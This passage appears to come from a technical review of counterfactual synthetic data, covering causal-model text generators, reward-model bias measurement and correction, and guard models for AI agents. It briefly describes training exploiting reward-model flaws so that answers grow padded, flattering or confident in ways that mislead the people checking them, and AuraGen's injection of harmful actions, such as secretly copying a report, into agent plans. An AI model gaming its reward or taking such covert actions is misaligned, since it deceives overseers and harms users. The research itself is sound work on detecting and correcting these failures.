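| Llama-3-8B | Atypical | 5 | 18 | 35 | 58 |

So at first, even the large model failed to express an atypical combination four times out of five. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to associations from pretraining. When a case combines high income with low spending, the model tends to write about high spending. This is a particular problem for counterfactual data, because changing one variable often produces an unusual combination.

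Some of the later improvement would have come from retrying alone. If every atypical combination had an 18% chance of success on each attempt, 45% would succeed within three attempts and 86% within ten, without any feedback. The 70B model reached 55% and 88%. For the 8B model, the same calculation gives 40% within ten attempts, well below the measured 58%, so feedback seems to matter more for that model. The calculation overestimates the effect of retrying because it treats all atypical combinations as equally hard. In an ablation, removing the loop lowered the share of correct fields from 99% to 66%, but this removed both the feedback and the extra attempts.

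Without the verifier, the system accepted every document, and only 45% of the fields were correct, with the rest wrong or missing. This is hard to reconcile with the result on ALARM, where the same 70B model got *every* field right in 66% of documents on the first attempt. The ablation used a different dataset, SynHealth, so 45% is probably a poor guide to how accurate an unchecked model would be on other datasets.

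### How discarding failures distorts the data

The obvious remedy for a faulty document is to throw it away. But if hard cases fail more often, the surviving documents no longer have the intended mix. Cheng and colleagues write the accepted distribution as

P_accepted(v) = P_intended(v) · φ(v) / Z

where φ(v) is the chance that a document for combination v passes, and Z is the average of that chance over all cases. The two distributions are equal only if φ is the same for every combination.

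Suppose we want 10,000 documents, a quarter of them atypical, and use the 70B model's success rates:

| | Intended | Accepted after one attempt | Accepted within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 7,500 | 6,150 | 7,425 |
| Atypical | 2,500 | 450 | 2,200 |
| Atypical share | 25% | 6.8% | 22.9% |

A quarter is the atypical share that fits the model's reported overall success rates of 66% and 96%. Elsewhere the paper gives that share as 6%, which would leave 1.4% after a single attempt.

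Even if every accepted document in the middle column is accurate, the dataset is still wrong. If the atypical cases are people with high incomes and low spending, the filter strengthens a shortcut by making income predict spending better than it should under the causal model.

Pairs are rejected more often than single documents because both members have to pass. If each member gets one attempt and the two succeed independently, a pair of typical cases survives 67% of the time, but a typical case paired with an atypical counterfactual survives only 15% of the time. The pairs with an atypical counterfactual are the most useful for breaking a model's reliance on a shortcut, because they go against the usual associations. With ten attempts each, the two survival rates rise to 98% and 87%.

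Cheng and colleagues offer a proof that more attempts always bring the accepted mix closer to the intended one, provided that feedback helps hard combinations most. The proof also needs to assume that hard combinations don't overtake easy ones. For example, two equally common combinations might succeed 10% and 20% of the time on the first attempt. If feedback makes the harder one certain to succeed on the second attempt and doesn't help the other, the harder one's share of the accepted documents rises from 33% to 74%, which is further from the intended 50%. This didn't happen in the measurements, where atypical cases always stayed behind typical ones.

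A user can use the log of failures to restore the intended mix, counting each accepted atypical document 5.6 times (1/0.18) and each typical one 1.2 times (1/0.82). But 450 atypical documents then have to represent 2,500, and weighting cannot recover a combination for which no document passed. It is better to reduce the number of failures. When Cheng and colleagues put three verified documents for similar atypical cases into the prompt, the 8B model's success rate on such cases rose from 58% to 74%.

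### The verifier's own mistakes

CausalSynth's verifier, a round-trip check, agreed with human annotators 97.8% of the time on ALARM. It did much better than the parser that checked Tailor's output, but its task is also much easier because the language model is prompted to state each value explicitly.

The inference model that judges free text accepts a value if the model's estimated probability that the document supports that value meets a threshold. Cheng and colleagues varied the threshold and compared the model's decisions with 500 human judgements. All figures after the first column are percentages.

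| Threshold | Accepted values that were right | Right values accepted | Correct fields in final data | Accepted documents with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 87.1 | 99.2 | 91.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | 92.6 | 97.8 | 95.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.85 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 98.5 | 90.1 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 99.8 | 78.2 | 94.3 | 0.8 |

A lenient verifier lets errors through, while a strict one rejects correct passages, which the language model then rewrites needlessly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy at 0.95 to these rewrites. The rewrites can't fully explain it, though, because if fewer than 1% of accepted documents contain a missed error, it is unclear where the other wrong fields come from.

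The remaining errors are probably concentrated in the rare, atypical cases. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes 2% of faulty documents. Typical cases produce few faulty documents, so only about 0.4% of their accepted documents would be wrong. For atypical cases, where 82% of attempts are faulty, the figure would be about 8%. The average error rate can therefore be low even when the rate is high among the atypical documents, which a counterfactual dataset depends on.

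Even a perfect verifier would guarantee only the listed values. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model writes the two documents in a pair independently. The notes describe the same simulated patient in two versions of events, but they can differ in style, detail and length.

### Fixing the author and the outline

*LIBERTy* keeps more of the text constant. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built it to test methods that explain a model's predictions, such as by estimating how much an applicant's gender affected a hiring score. To grade such an estimate, they need to know how changing the gender changes the prediction. They wrote three causal models and had GPT-4o generate interviews with nurses, patients' posts on a medical forum, and personal statements for job applications. The texts average 310 to 350 words, and the test sets contain 932 to 1,317 pairs.

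GPT-4o receives the facts, a persona (a few details about the writer's work, hobbies or family) and a template (an outline, sometimes abstracted from a real post). Toker and colleagues treat the persona and template as noise. To make a counterfactual, they keep the persona, the template and the numerical noise, change one fact, recompute its descendants, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They set its temperature to zero so that it always picks the likeliest next word.

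One published pair shows why it helps to store the noise. Changing a male nurse in the psychiatric department to female also changes the department to intensive care. The model numbers the departments from 0 to 3, with intensive care as 1 and psychiatry as 2. For a nurse of this race, the equation rounds 0.9 + u for a man and 0.4 + u for a woman, where u is the noise. Since the man worked in psychiatry, u must lie between 0.6 and 1.6. The woman's value is then between 1.0 and 2.0, which could round to either department. Someone who saw only the interview couldn't tell which was right, but the simulation can compute it from the stored u. Since the result was intensive care, u must have been below 1.1.

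The equations also determine the label of each counterfactual, which doesn't always change from the original. In the job applications, more education can raise the applicant's quality rating. In the forum posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so removing a symptom doesn't change the diagnosis.

### What deterministic decoding guarantees

Toker and colleagues argue that a true structural counterfactual requires deterministic decoding. If GPT-4o chose its words at random, that unrecorded randomness would also create differences between the two texts in a pair.

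By the formal definition, their pairs qualify. GPT-4o is part of the causal model, as the function that turns facts, persona and template into text. But determinism only means that the same prompt gives the same text. It places no limit on how much the text changes when the prompt changes by one word, and any early difference feeds into every later choice. (In practice, hosted models don't always return identical texts even at temperature zero.)

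The published examples contain changes that the causal model didn't call for:

- When an applicant's socioeconomic background goes from low to medium, the new statement adds that she has led teams.
- The nurse holds the same licence in both interviews, but first trained as a registered nurse in one and as a practical nurse in the other.
- A patient loses the symptom of slight weakness, and the new post complains of struggling to keep up with a niece and nephew. The original had no such complaint, so the edit has partly put back what it removed.

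Under the formal definition, all of these count as effects of the changed fact, because GPT-4o's function produced them. A hiring model that prefers the second statement may be responding to the leadership experience, but the benchmark will count that preference as an effect of the applicant's background.

Randomness can also be controlled without making decoding deterministic. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) used a sampler that adds a random number to each possible word's score and picks the word with the highest total. Reusing those numbers after a change to the text keeps the randomness fixed. They had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original numbers, it matched for about two sentences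 before diverging. Lyra ends up alone with her regrets, while Maeve wishes for a lost love and gets him back. The name change alone had shifted the model's probabilities enough to change the ending, which can also happen with deterministic decoding.

Ravfogel and colleagues independently developed a similar method for texts whose random numbers nobody recorded. It draws numbers that would have produced the observed words. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had put the museum in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions moved it to Rome. One that did also changed the founding date from 1308 to 1108 and made the founder a pope.

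Which counterfactual wording counts as correct depends on the sampler. Suppose a model gives word A a probability of 60% and word B 40%, and a change to the prompt makes this 70% and 30%. If Chatzi and colleagues' sampler picked A the first time, it will pick A again, because A has become more likely relative to B. Another sampler might draw a number between 0 and 1 and use it for both prompts, picking A if the number is below 0.6 for the old prompt and if it is above 0.3 for the new one. This sampler also produces both words at the right rates, but half of the original As turn into Bs. No amount of data on how often each word appears can establish which sampler gives the "real" counterfactual, so researchers have to choose one.

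Replaying the randomness also has a practical drawback. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) used it to rewrite students' work so that it would earn a different score on one criterion while staying close to the original, with adjustable influence from the replayed noise. The table shows how similar the rewrites were to the originals, from 0 to 1, and how well the intended scores agreed with an automatic grader's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All three versions use Llama-3.1-8B.

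| Version | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: agreement | Essays: similarity | Essays: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hit target scores, ordinary sampling | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Same training, replayed noise | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Trained only to imitate students, replayed noise | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

For short summaries, the replayed noise kept a little more of the student's wording with almost no loss of agreement. For essays, it doubled the similarity but reduced agreement by a third. The last version mostly reproduced the original regardless of the target score. McNichols and colleagues call the noise model a modelling choice, since real students plan and revise instead of producing one word after another.

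### How well LIBERTy's texts express their facts

Thirteen annotators checked samples of LIBERTy's texts. They found 97.9% of the intended values stated or clearly implied in the nurse interviews, 100% in the forum posts and 84.7% in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect the figure for job applications is lower because GPT-4o is reluctant to write about sensitive attributes in them.

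Each application should express eight values. If 84.7% of values are expressed and omissions are independent, only about 26% of applications contain all eight. Omissions probably cluster in certain texts, so the true figure should be higher, but at least a large minority of applications must be incomplete. Toker and colleagues describe no step that rejects such texts. This avoids CausalSynth's selection bias, but it means that some edits in the data never appear in the text.

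The annotators also rated whether the second text of a pair could come from the same person in a parallel world where the fact was different. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5, and 4.07 for job applications. This rating measures plausibility, so a pair in which the applicant has led teams in one world but not in the other would easily score well.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

With known effects in hand, Toker and colleagues measured how strongly several models react to each fact. They added up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities of the three possible outcomes and averaged over pairs. These are some of the results for predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work:

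| | Race | Gender | Age | Department | Years as a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect in the causal model | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the simulated data | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted only | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.26 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that the prompted models are notably insensitive to demographic facts, and suggest that developers trained them to be. I put little weight on that explanation. Llama barely reacts to anything in this dataset, including the department. GPT-4o reacts more strongly to race than any other model they tested, and more than the causal model warrants. In the job applications, its score for gender (0.21) is low, but so are its scores for professional certificates (0.23) and volunteering (0.25).

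A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned models learned the simulation's invented associations from 1,500 examples, while the prompted models never saw them. The incidental rewording also makes the small scores harder to interpret, because a model that ignored gender completely would still change its prediction a little when the rest of the statement changed.

The benchmark also tests free rewriting. Gemini 1.5 Pro edited each text directly to reflect a changed fact, and Toker and colleagues estimated the true effect from the resulting change in a model's prediction. The average error was 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The error was 0.34 when they instead used similar existing texts that already had the new value, with a fine-tuned model judging similarity. On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews with human-written counterfactuals, free rewriting had done better than this kind of matching.

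The reversal is weaker evidence against free rewriting than it looks. In the simulated job market, changing an applicant's gender can change the applicant's education, because one of the equations makes education depend on gender. Gemini had no access to the equations, and without them a sensible editor would leave the education unchanged. In a smaller test, prompts that specified which other facts to hold fixed or let vary reduced the error only from 0.59 to between 0.54 and 0.57, but they didn't specify *how* the facts should vary.

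### The causal model and the missing training test

All of these counterfactuals are correct relative to written or estimated equations. LIBERTy's equations code race as a number from 0 to 3, so before rounding, changing Black to White has twice the direct effect on education of changing Black to Hispanic. Toker and colleagues only need a known process to grade explanations against, so invented equations are enough. They don't present this ratio as a fact about the world. Training a hiring model on the same data would teach it those equations.

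Estimating the causal model from real data doesn't remove the problem. Cheng and colleagues tried this with 1,000 simulated ALARM records, so that they could compare the result with the true model. One standard algorithm made 12 errors in a network of 46 links. Yet when they tested whether variables that should be independent were, the rate of false positives rose only from the expected 5% to 8.8%. Such tests can miss the errors that matter most here. Training and grade are correlated whether training causes grade or grade causes training, but giving Ben more training raises his grade only if training causes grade. Cheng and colleagues therefore claim exactness only under the assumed model.

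Neither study trained a model on its counterfactual pairs, although the simulations are well suited to that experiment. CausalSynth evaluates only the quality of its data, and LIBERTy deliberately keeps counterfactuals out of its training sets because real datasets rarely contain them. One could fine-tune one model on 1,500 separate job applications and another on 750 applications with a counterfactual for each, then compare each model's sensitivities with the true effects. A third training set, with free rewrites in place of the structural counterfactuals, would show whether the equations helped.

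## Measuring and cancelling unintended changes in reward-model data

Reward models, which score a language model's answers and so steer its training, learn from pairs of answers to the same question, each with a label for the answer that a person chose. In the usual Bradley–Terry formula, answer A beats answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning.

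Training a language model to earn high scores from a reward model exploits any flaw in those scores. In *BiasReducer*, Shuang Liu, Yongliang Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model against a published reward model. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words on average, and a judge model rated them much higher for needless wordiness, but their quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. Padding is mostly a nuisance, but the same mechanism becomes a safety problem when the reward model favours a confident tone or agreement with the user, because training then produces answers that look right to the people who should be catching the errors.

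Pairs of answers that differ in one attribute could reveal such a preference, since any gap between their scores would be the effect of that attribute. Training on these pairs with suitable labels could also remove the preference. Both uses require the two answers in a pair to be otherwise identical.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A language model asked to make a film review negative will often correct its spelling too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, worked out how to measure the effect of an attribute in spite of this. They compared three estimates:

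- The naive estimate is the average score of answers that have the attribute minus the average score of those that don't.
- The single-rewrite estimate has GPT-4o flip the attribute in each answer, with an instruction to change nothing else, and compares the rewrite with the original.
- The double-rewrite estimate has GPT-4o flip the attribute back again, and compares the second rewrite with the first.

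Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for correct spelling. The data contain equal numbers of positive reviews, which all have typos, and negative reviews, which have none. GPT-4o fixes every typo.

| Review | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with typos | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
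| Negative, no typos | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The true effect of sentiment is 2. The naive estimate is 1, because the positive reviews lose a point for their typos. The single-rewrite estimates average 1.5. The double-rewrite estimate is exactly 2, because GPT-4o has rewritten both texts in the comparison, so neither has typos.

The general argument needs two assumptions. Let W be the attribute, Z everything that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ everything that rewriting may disturb, such as spelling and tone. The first assumption is that the disturbance doesn't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a review negative as when it makes one positive. The second is that the disturbance simply adds to the score:

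score = a(W, Z) + b(ξ)

Now take an answer with the attribute. The first rewrite removes it and scores a(0, Z) + b(ξ′). The second restores it and scores a(1, Z) + b(ξ″). The difference is

a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ″) − b(ξ′).

Since ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is then unbiased, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n answers. They present the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can work under some conditions. The single-rewrite estimate uses the original text's b(ξ) instead of b(ξ″), and b(ξ) need not cancel b(ξ′).

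### Tests with known effects

Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, using an attribute that shouldn't affect a review's score: whether it begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that do. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 when rewritten again to begin with a vowel. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is −2 points, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

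Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model and length as the attribute. The researchers varied the sample from one where length and sentiment were unrelated to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate rose steeply, while both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards. The correction therefore matters a lot when the original texts have a flaw that GPT-4o reliably repairs, and much less otherwise.

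For several published reward models, the naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. One of these models, from the company NCSOFT, was designed to correct an earlier model's biases, including its preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, it reduced this preference less than it first seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

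Eight randomly chosen answers in the appendix illustrate the correction for length. One opens in lower case with "it evolved from the very first first person shooters" and scores 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scores 0.155, and its shortened version of that rewrite scores 0.147. Both rewrites are tidier than the original, so most of the apparent benefit of length in this example came from tidiness. Averaged over the eight answers, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to settle how large the effect is, but all eight single-rewrite differences favour the longer text, compared with five of the double-rewrite differences.

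In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting on answers padded with redundant phrases, and models still preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. So Reber and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement.

### When the errors don't cancel

The first assumption fails if one rewrite changes something besides the target attribute and the next rewrite changes it back. In one published example, an answer lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to do for a student. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to", which presumably made the list false. The second rewrite restored the meaning. The original scored 0.107, the negative version 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109, so the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of sentiment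 is 0.070. An unknown part of that is the effect of being wrong, because truth changed along with sentiment in both rewrites. Rewriting again can't separate the two effects.

Sometimes the attribute doesn't apply to the text. Two rewrites turned an assistant's neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". In another case, an answer labelled negative called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, and two rewrites changed this to a "disappointing example". The single-rewrite estimate for that answer is 0.002, while the double-rewrite estimate is 0.052, because only the second rewrite made the answer negative. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and use only datasets where the attribute is well defined.

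The second assumption fails if the disturbance changes how much the attribute matters. Suppose the reward model in the table gave 2 points for positive sentiment in clean text but only 1 point in text full of typos. The true effect for a review with typos would then be 1, but the double-rewrite estimate would still be 2 because it compares only texts that GPT-4o has polished. The estimate would be correct for those texts but not for the original data.

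Each comparison pairs a text that GPT-4o has rewritten once with one it has rewritten twice. Cancellation also requires both texts to end up with the same unintended changes. If each rewrite adds a little more polish, some of the difference remains.

*VoirDire* (2026), which corrects the biases of language models used as judges, splits the change that a rewrite causes in a judge's score into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other unintended changes, and the judge's noise. It concludes that checks on the rewrites needn't remove every error, as long as the unintended changes stay small relative to the intended one.

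### Regenerating both members of a pair

The same reasoning suggests that a structured pipeline should generate both texts in each pair, the original from its unedited structure and the counterfactual from the edited one, as Chi and Wang do with their proofs. This is an inference from RATE, whose experiments did not test it. If the pipeline regenerates only the edited text, the generator's style can reveal the label, as in AMRFact. For the pen problem, the generator would write one text from `3 * 4 - 5` and another from `3 * 4 + 5`, so its stylistic habits would appear in both.

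A structured pipeline can do this more evenly than RATE can, since each text goes through the generator exactly once. However, the training set loses its human-written text unless the originals are kept as extra examples. Two separate generations will also invent different names and settings unless the generator gets the same background for both, as with Toker and colleagues' personas and templates. Regeneration also can't remove artifacts of the edit itself. For example, Tailor's sentence about a bike riding a lady would be equally absurd whether a person or the generator wrote the sentence paired with it.

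A model may pick up such marks easily. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuned text-embedding models can tell with very high accuracy which language model wrote a text. According to the literature reviewed in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), such fingerprints survive paraphrasing and translation. Rewriting also pushes texts in consistent directions. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers that guess a writer's traits placed writers in older age groups after a language model had rewritten their texts, a large shift of 1.09 standard deviations.

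A search found no study that trains a classifier to tell regenerated answers from original ones in reward-model data. Such a test would be easy to run, but it wouldn't show whether traces of regeneration predict the label. To test that, researchers can hide the part of the example that should decide the label and check whether a classifier can still predict it, as Utama and colleagues did with Falsesum's articles. The human edits of Kaushik and colleagues pass this kind of test. In their data on inference between sentences, a classifier that saw only the second sentence was right for 69% of the original pairs. When they trained it on the original and edited pairs together, it did hardly better than guessing. Their workers had revised each example towards both of the other labels, so knowing that an example had been edited didn't help predict its label.

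When regenerating both texts isn't practical, a control edit can serve a similar purpose. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) measures how much a question-answering model depends on finding the correct answer in its source text. One edit masks the answer, and a placebo edit masks some other words. Both insert the same mask, so subtracting one result from the other cancels the effect of the mask itself.

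### Rewriting only the rejected answer

Reward-model researchers have mostly trained on one-sided pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that models overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To measure the bias, they regenerated both answers following the RATE method, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. To correct the bias, they took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature, left the chosen answer unchanged, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected one.

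After fine-tuning, the reward models' average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

In these training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's style in general. That can't explain the gains, because both answers in each test pair had been rewritten and a general penalty would lower both scores. But GPT-4o added the jargon in both training and testing, so the reward models may have learned to recognise the particular way it adds jargon. This test doesn't show whether they also improved on jargon written by people.

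The two increases have a simpler explanation. The added feature always appears in the rejected response, so training teaches the model to penalize the feature, when the aim was to teach the model to ignore it. People often prefer a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues say that before this training, the models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery less than people did, so the training overcorrected both.

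*RewardExplainer* (Jingyi He, Nier Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses one-sided pairs but doesn't list the biases beforehand. A language model proposes why one answer outscored another, for instance because it opens with a summary. The researchers then add that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and the proposal passes if the first score rises and the second falls. Testing in both directions guards against generator style better than testing in one. If rewriting by itself adds a fixed amount d to any score and the behaviour is worth e, the scores change by d + e and d − e, so the proposal passes only if e is larger than the absolute value of d. On one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's proposals passed after training, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's.

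The correction step drops this symmetry. It keeps the preferred answer and writes the suspected bias into the rejected one, so again only the rejected answers carry the generator's marks. A filter checks that the preferred answer is still better in substance, but it doesn't remove those marks.

### Naming the attributes first

Srivastava and colleagues' *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, whose theorem on ideal edits came up earlier, starts from what *should* matter. Its method, called Crome, has three steps:

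1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) names the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of these attributes. An improved version should beat its original, and a degraded version should lose to its original.
3. The researchers take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any good there, so the pair gets the label "tie".

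For a tie, the training loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the Bradley–Terry function. The loss is lowest at d = 0, which teaches the model to ignore any differences that remain between the answers when quality no longer counts. Nobody has to list those differences, so in principle they include the generator's style. However, a reward model could learn to give two answers equal scores only when both are off-topic, and still reward style in other cases.

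Rewriting in both directions also spreads the generator's stylistic traces over winners and losers. Filtering may undo that balance, because Srivastava and colleagues keep only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model has low confidence or is wrong. If that model scores polished text higher, it will easily pick a polished improvement as the winner, so the filter will discard the pair. It will more often wrongly prefer a polished but degraded answer, so the filter will keep that pair. The remaining pairs could then mostly train the new reward model to penalise machine polish.

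The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made partly from answers to other questions.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
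| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome scored 6.5 to 12.4 points higher than RRM on safety and 1.4 to 10 points higher on reasoning. On hard chat questions, it scored lower than RRM in three of the six comparisons. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, with ties in the rest.

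The evidence on robustness is more modest. reWordBench rewords the inputs or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of the benchmark's 23 kinds of change, but it lost 19.8% of its accuracy between RewardBench and reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. So most of its lead on reWordBench was already present on RewardBench.

In ablations by Srivastava and colleagues, all the kinds of ties they tried improved on training with the upgraded and degraded answers alone. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. For reWordBench, the best ties came from raising the losing answer to the winner's quality while keeping its style, so that the two differed only in irrelevant ways. In theory, these ties train the model more directly to ignore such differences, but they rely on a language model to match the quality exactly.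 Plain paraphrases labelled as ties carry a similar risk, since a paraphrase may accidentally change the content.

The quality of the rewriting model also matters. When Crome used the weaker Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini, it averaged 85.2, and its gain over ordinary training fell from 6.6 points to 4.5. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as a sign that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge. With Gemma, Crome also scored lower than RRM on hard chat questions, 68.8 against 72.0.

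A list of attributes is only partly an intermediate representation. It identifies one thing to change, but it describes what makes answers good in general and doesn't contain the content of any particular answer. An answer can't be regenerated from the word "accuracy" alone, so the language model has to work from the original text, and no program can compute the new label. In practice, Crome is free rewriting with a schema for the edits. A pipeline could come closer to using a structured representation by breaking an answer into separate claims, falsifying one, and writing one version from the original list and the other from the altered list.

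### Using rewrites without making them labelled data

Several projects from 2026 avoid the problem of marked training pairs by not training on rewritten answers as winners or losers. The score in many reward models is a weighted sum of internal features, w · h. *BiasReducer* finds the direction C in which those features vary with an attribute such as length, and changes only the weights:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

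With λ = 1, the new weights ignore that direction entirely. The method uses rewritten answers to help learn which features track which attribute. To account for traces the generator leaves in these rewrites, it reserves one coordinate for changes that all rewrites share. For verbosity and emoji, it also subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite.

Shuang Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same reward models on counterfactual pairs built around the same attributes. These are average accuracies over five reward models:

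| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| RRM | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

Counterfactual pairs helped least, though the comparison covers only one way of building them. The first two tests also favour strong corrections. In Arena-StyleConflict, people always preferred the shorter answer, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. Training new models with the corrected reward model is a better test of whether the correction went too far. The small Qwen model's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality rating was 4.53 instead of 4.29. A Llama model's answers also became shorter, and their quality stayed the same.

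*DynaCF* (Fengyuan Liu, Yongliang Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to decide how much weight each training pair gets. It uses fixed rules to strip formatting, padding or stock phrases from the chosen answer, which avoids adding a language model's style to the text. If the chosen answer's score lead over the rejected one changes a lot, the reward model is probably relying on presentation, and the pair gets less weight. For example, a drop in the lead from 1.0 to 0.4 is a change of 0.6, which lowers the pair's weight from 1 to 0.4. A reversal lowers the weight more, but no weight falls below 0.1.

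On the hardest part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% with Qwen3-8B. Continually updating the weights during training raised Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy to 73.1%, from 69.0% with ordinary training. Computing them only once, before training, lowered it to 66.4%, because an untrained reward model hasn't yet acquired the shortcuts that the test is meant to detect. The rules alter only chosen answers, so the method can't detect shortcuts in rejected ones.

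## Editing agents' plans to train safety models

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending e-mails, editing files or making payments. A guard model judges whether an agent's plan or action is safe, ideally before it takes effect. Like reward models, guard models learn from labelled examples, but examples of unsafe behaviour are hard to collect. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) explains that records of harmful behaviour are rare, differ between agent systems and seldom become public. Labelling them also requires experts to find the harmful step in a long record.

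Researchers therefore generate the examples. The easiest way is to ask a language model for safe and unsafe records, but the two sets will differ in more than safety. If a tool for deleting files appears mostly in unsafe records, a guard can learn that deleting is unsafe, much as hate-speech classifiers learned to react to the name of a group. The guard would then stop an agent from emptying a spam folder. Changing one step of a plan and keeping the rest should prevent this, because the same task, tools and topic appear under both labels.

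A plan is convenient to edit because it is already a list of tool calls and doesn't have to be parsed from text. Regeneration produces further actions instead of prose. The difficulty is that each action changes the situation for every later step.

### Injecting a risk into a harmless plan

AuraGen, the data generator of Huang and colleagues, works in three stages:

1. A language model reads a description of an environment, its tools and some constraints. It writes a user's request and a harmless plan for carrying it out.
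2. The program picks one of eight kinds of risk, such as financial loss or a privacy violation, and one of four kinds of edit. A language model edits the plan accordingly.
3. A scoring model rates the edited plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and a filter keeps or discards it.

The four kinds of edit change one action, replace several consecutive actions, cut the plan short and add a harmful ending, or replace the middle but keep the original last action. The last kind trains a guard model not to judge a plan by its outcome alone. Because the program picks the risk before the edit, the label is known in advance, as long as the edited plan contains that risk.

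Two of the scoring criteria address problems from earlier sections. One is whether the injected action matches its risk label, which should catch unrealized edits. The other is whether the next original action still makes sense after the injected one. A plan that deletes the payment records and then updates the account balances fails this criterion, while a plan that secretly copies a report and leaves the original in place passes. The second criterion therefore probably favours harms that don't disturb the rest of the task over destructive mistakes, which is another case of selection bias from filtering.

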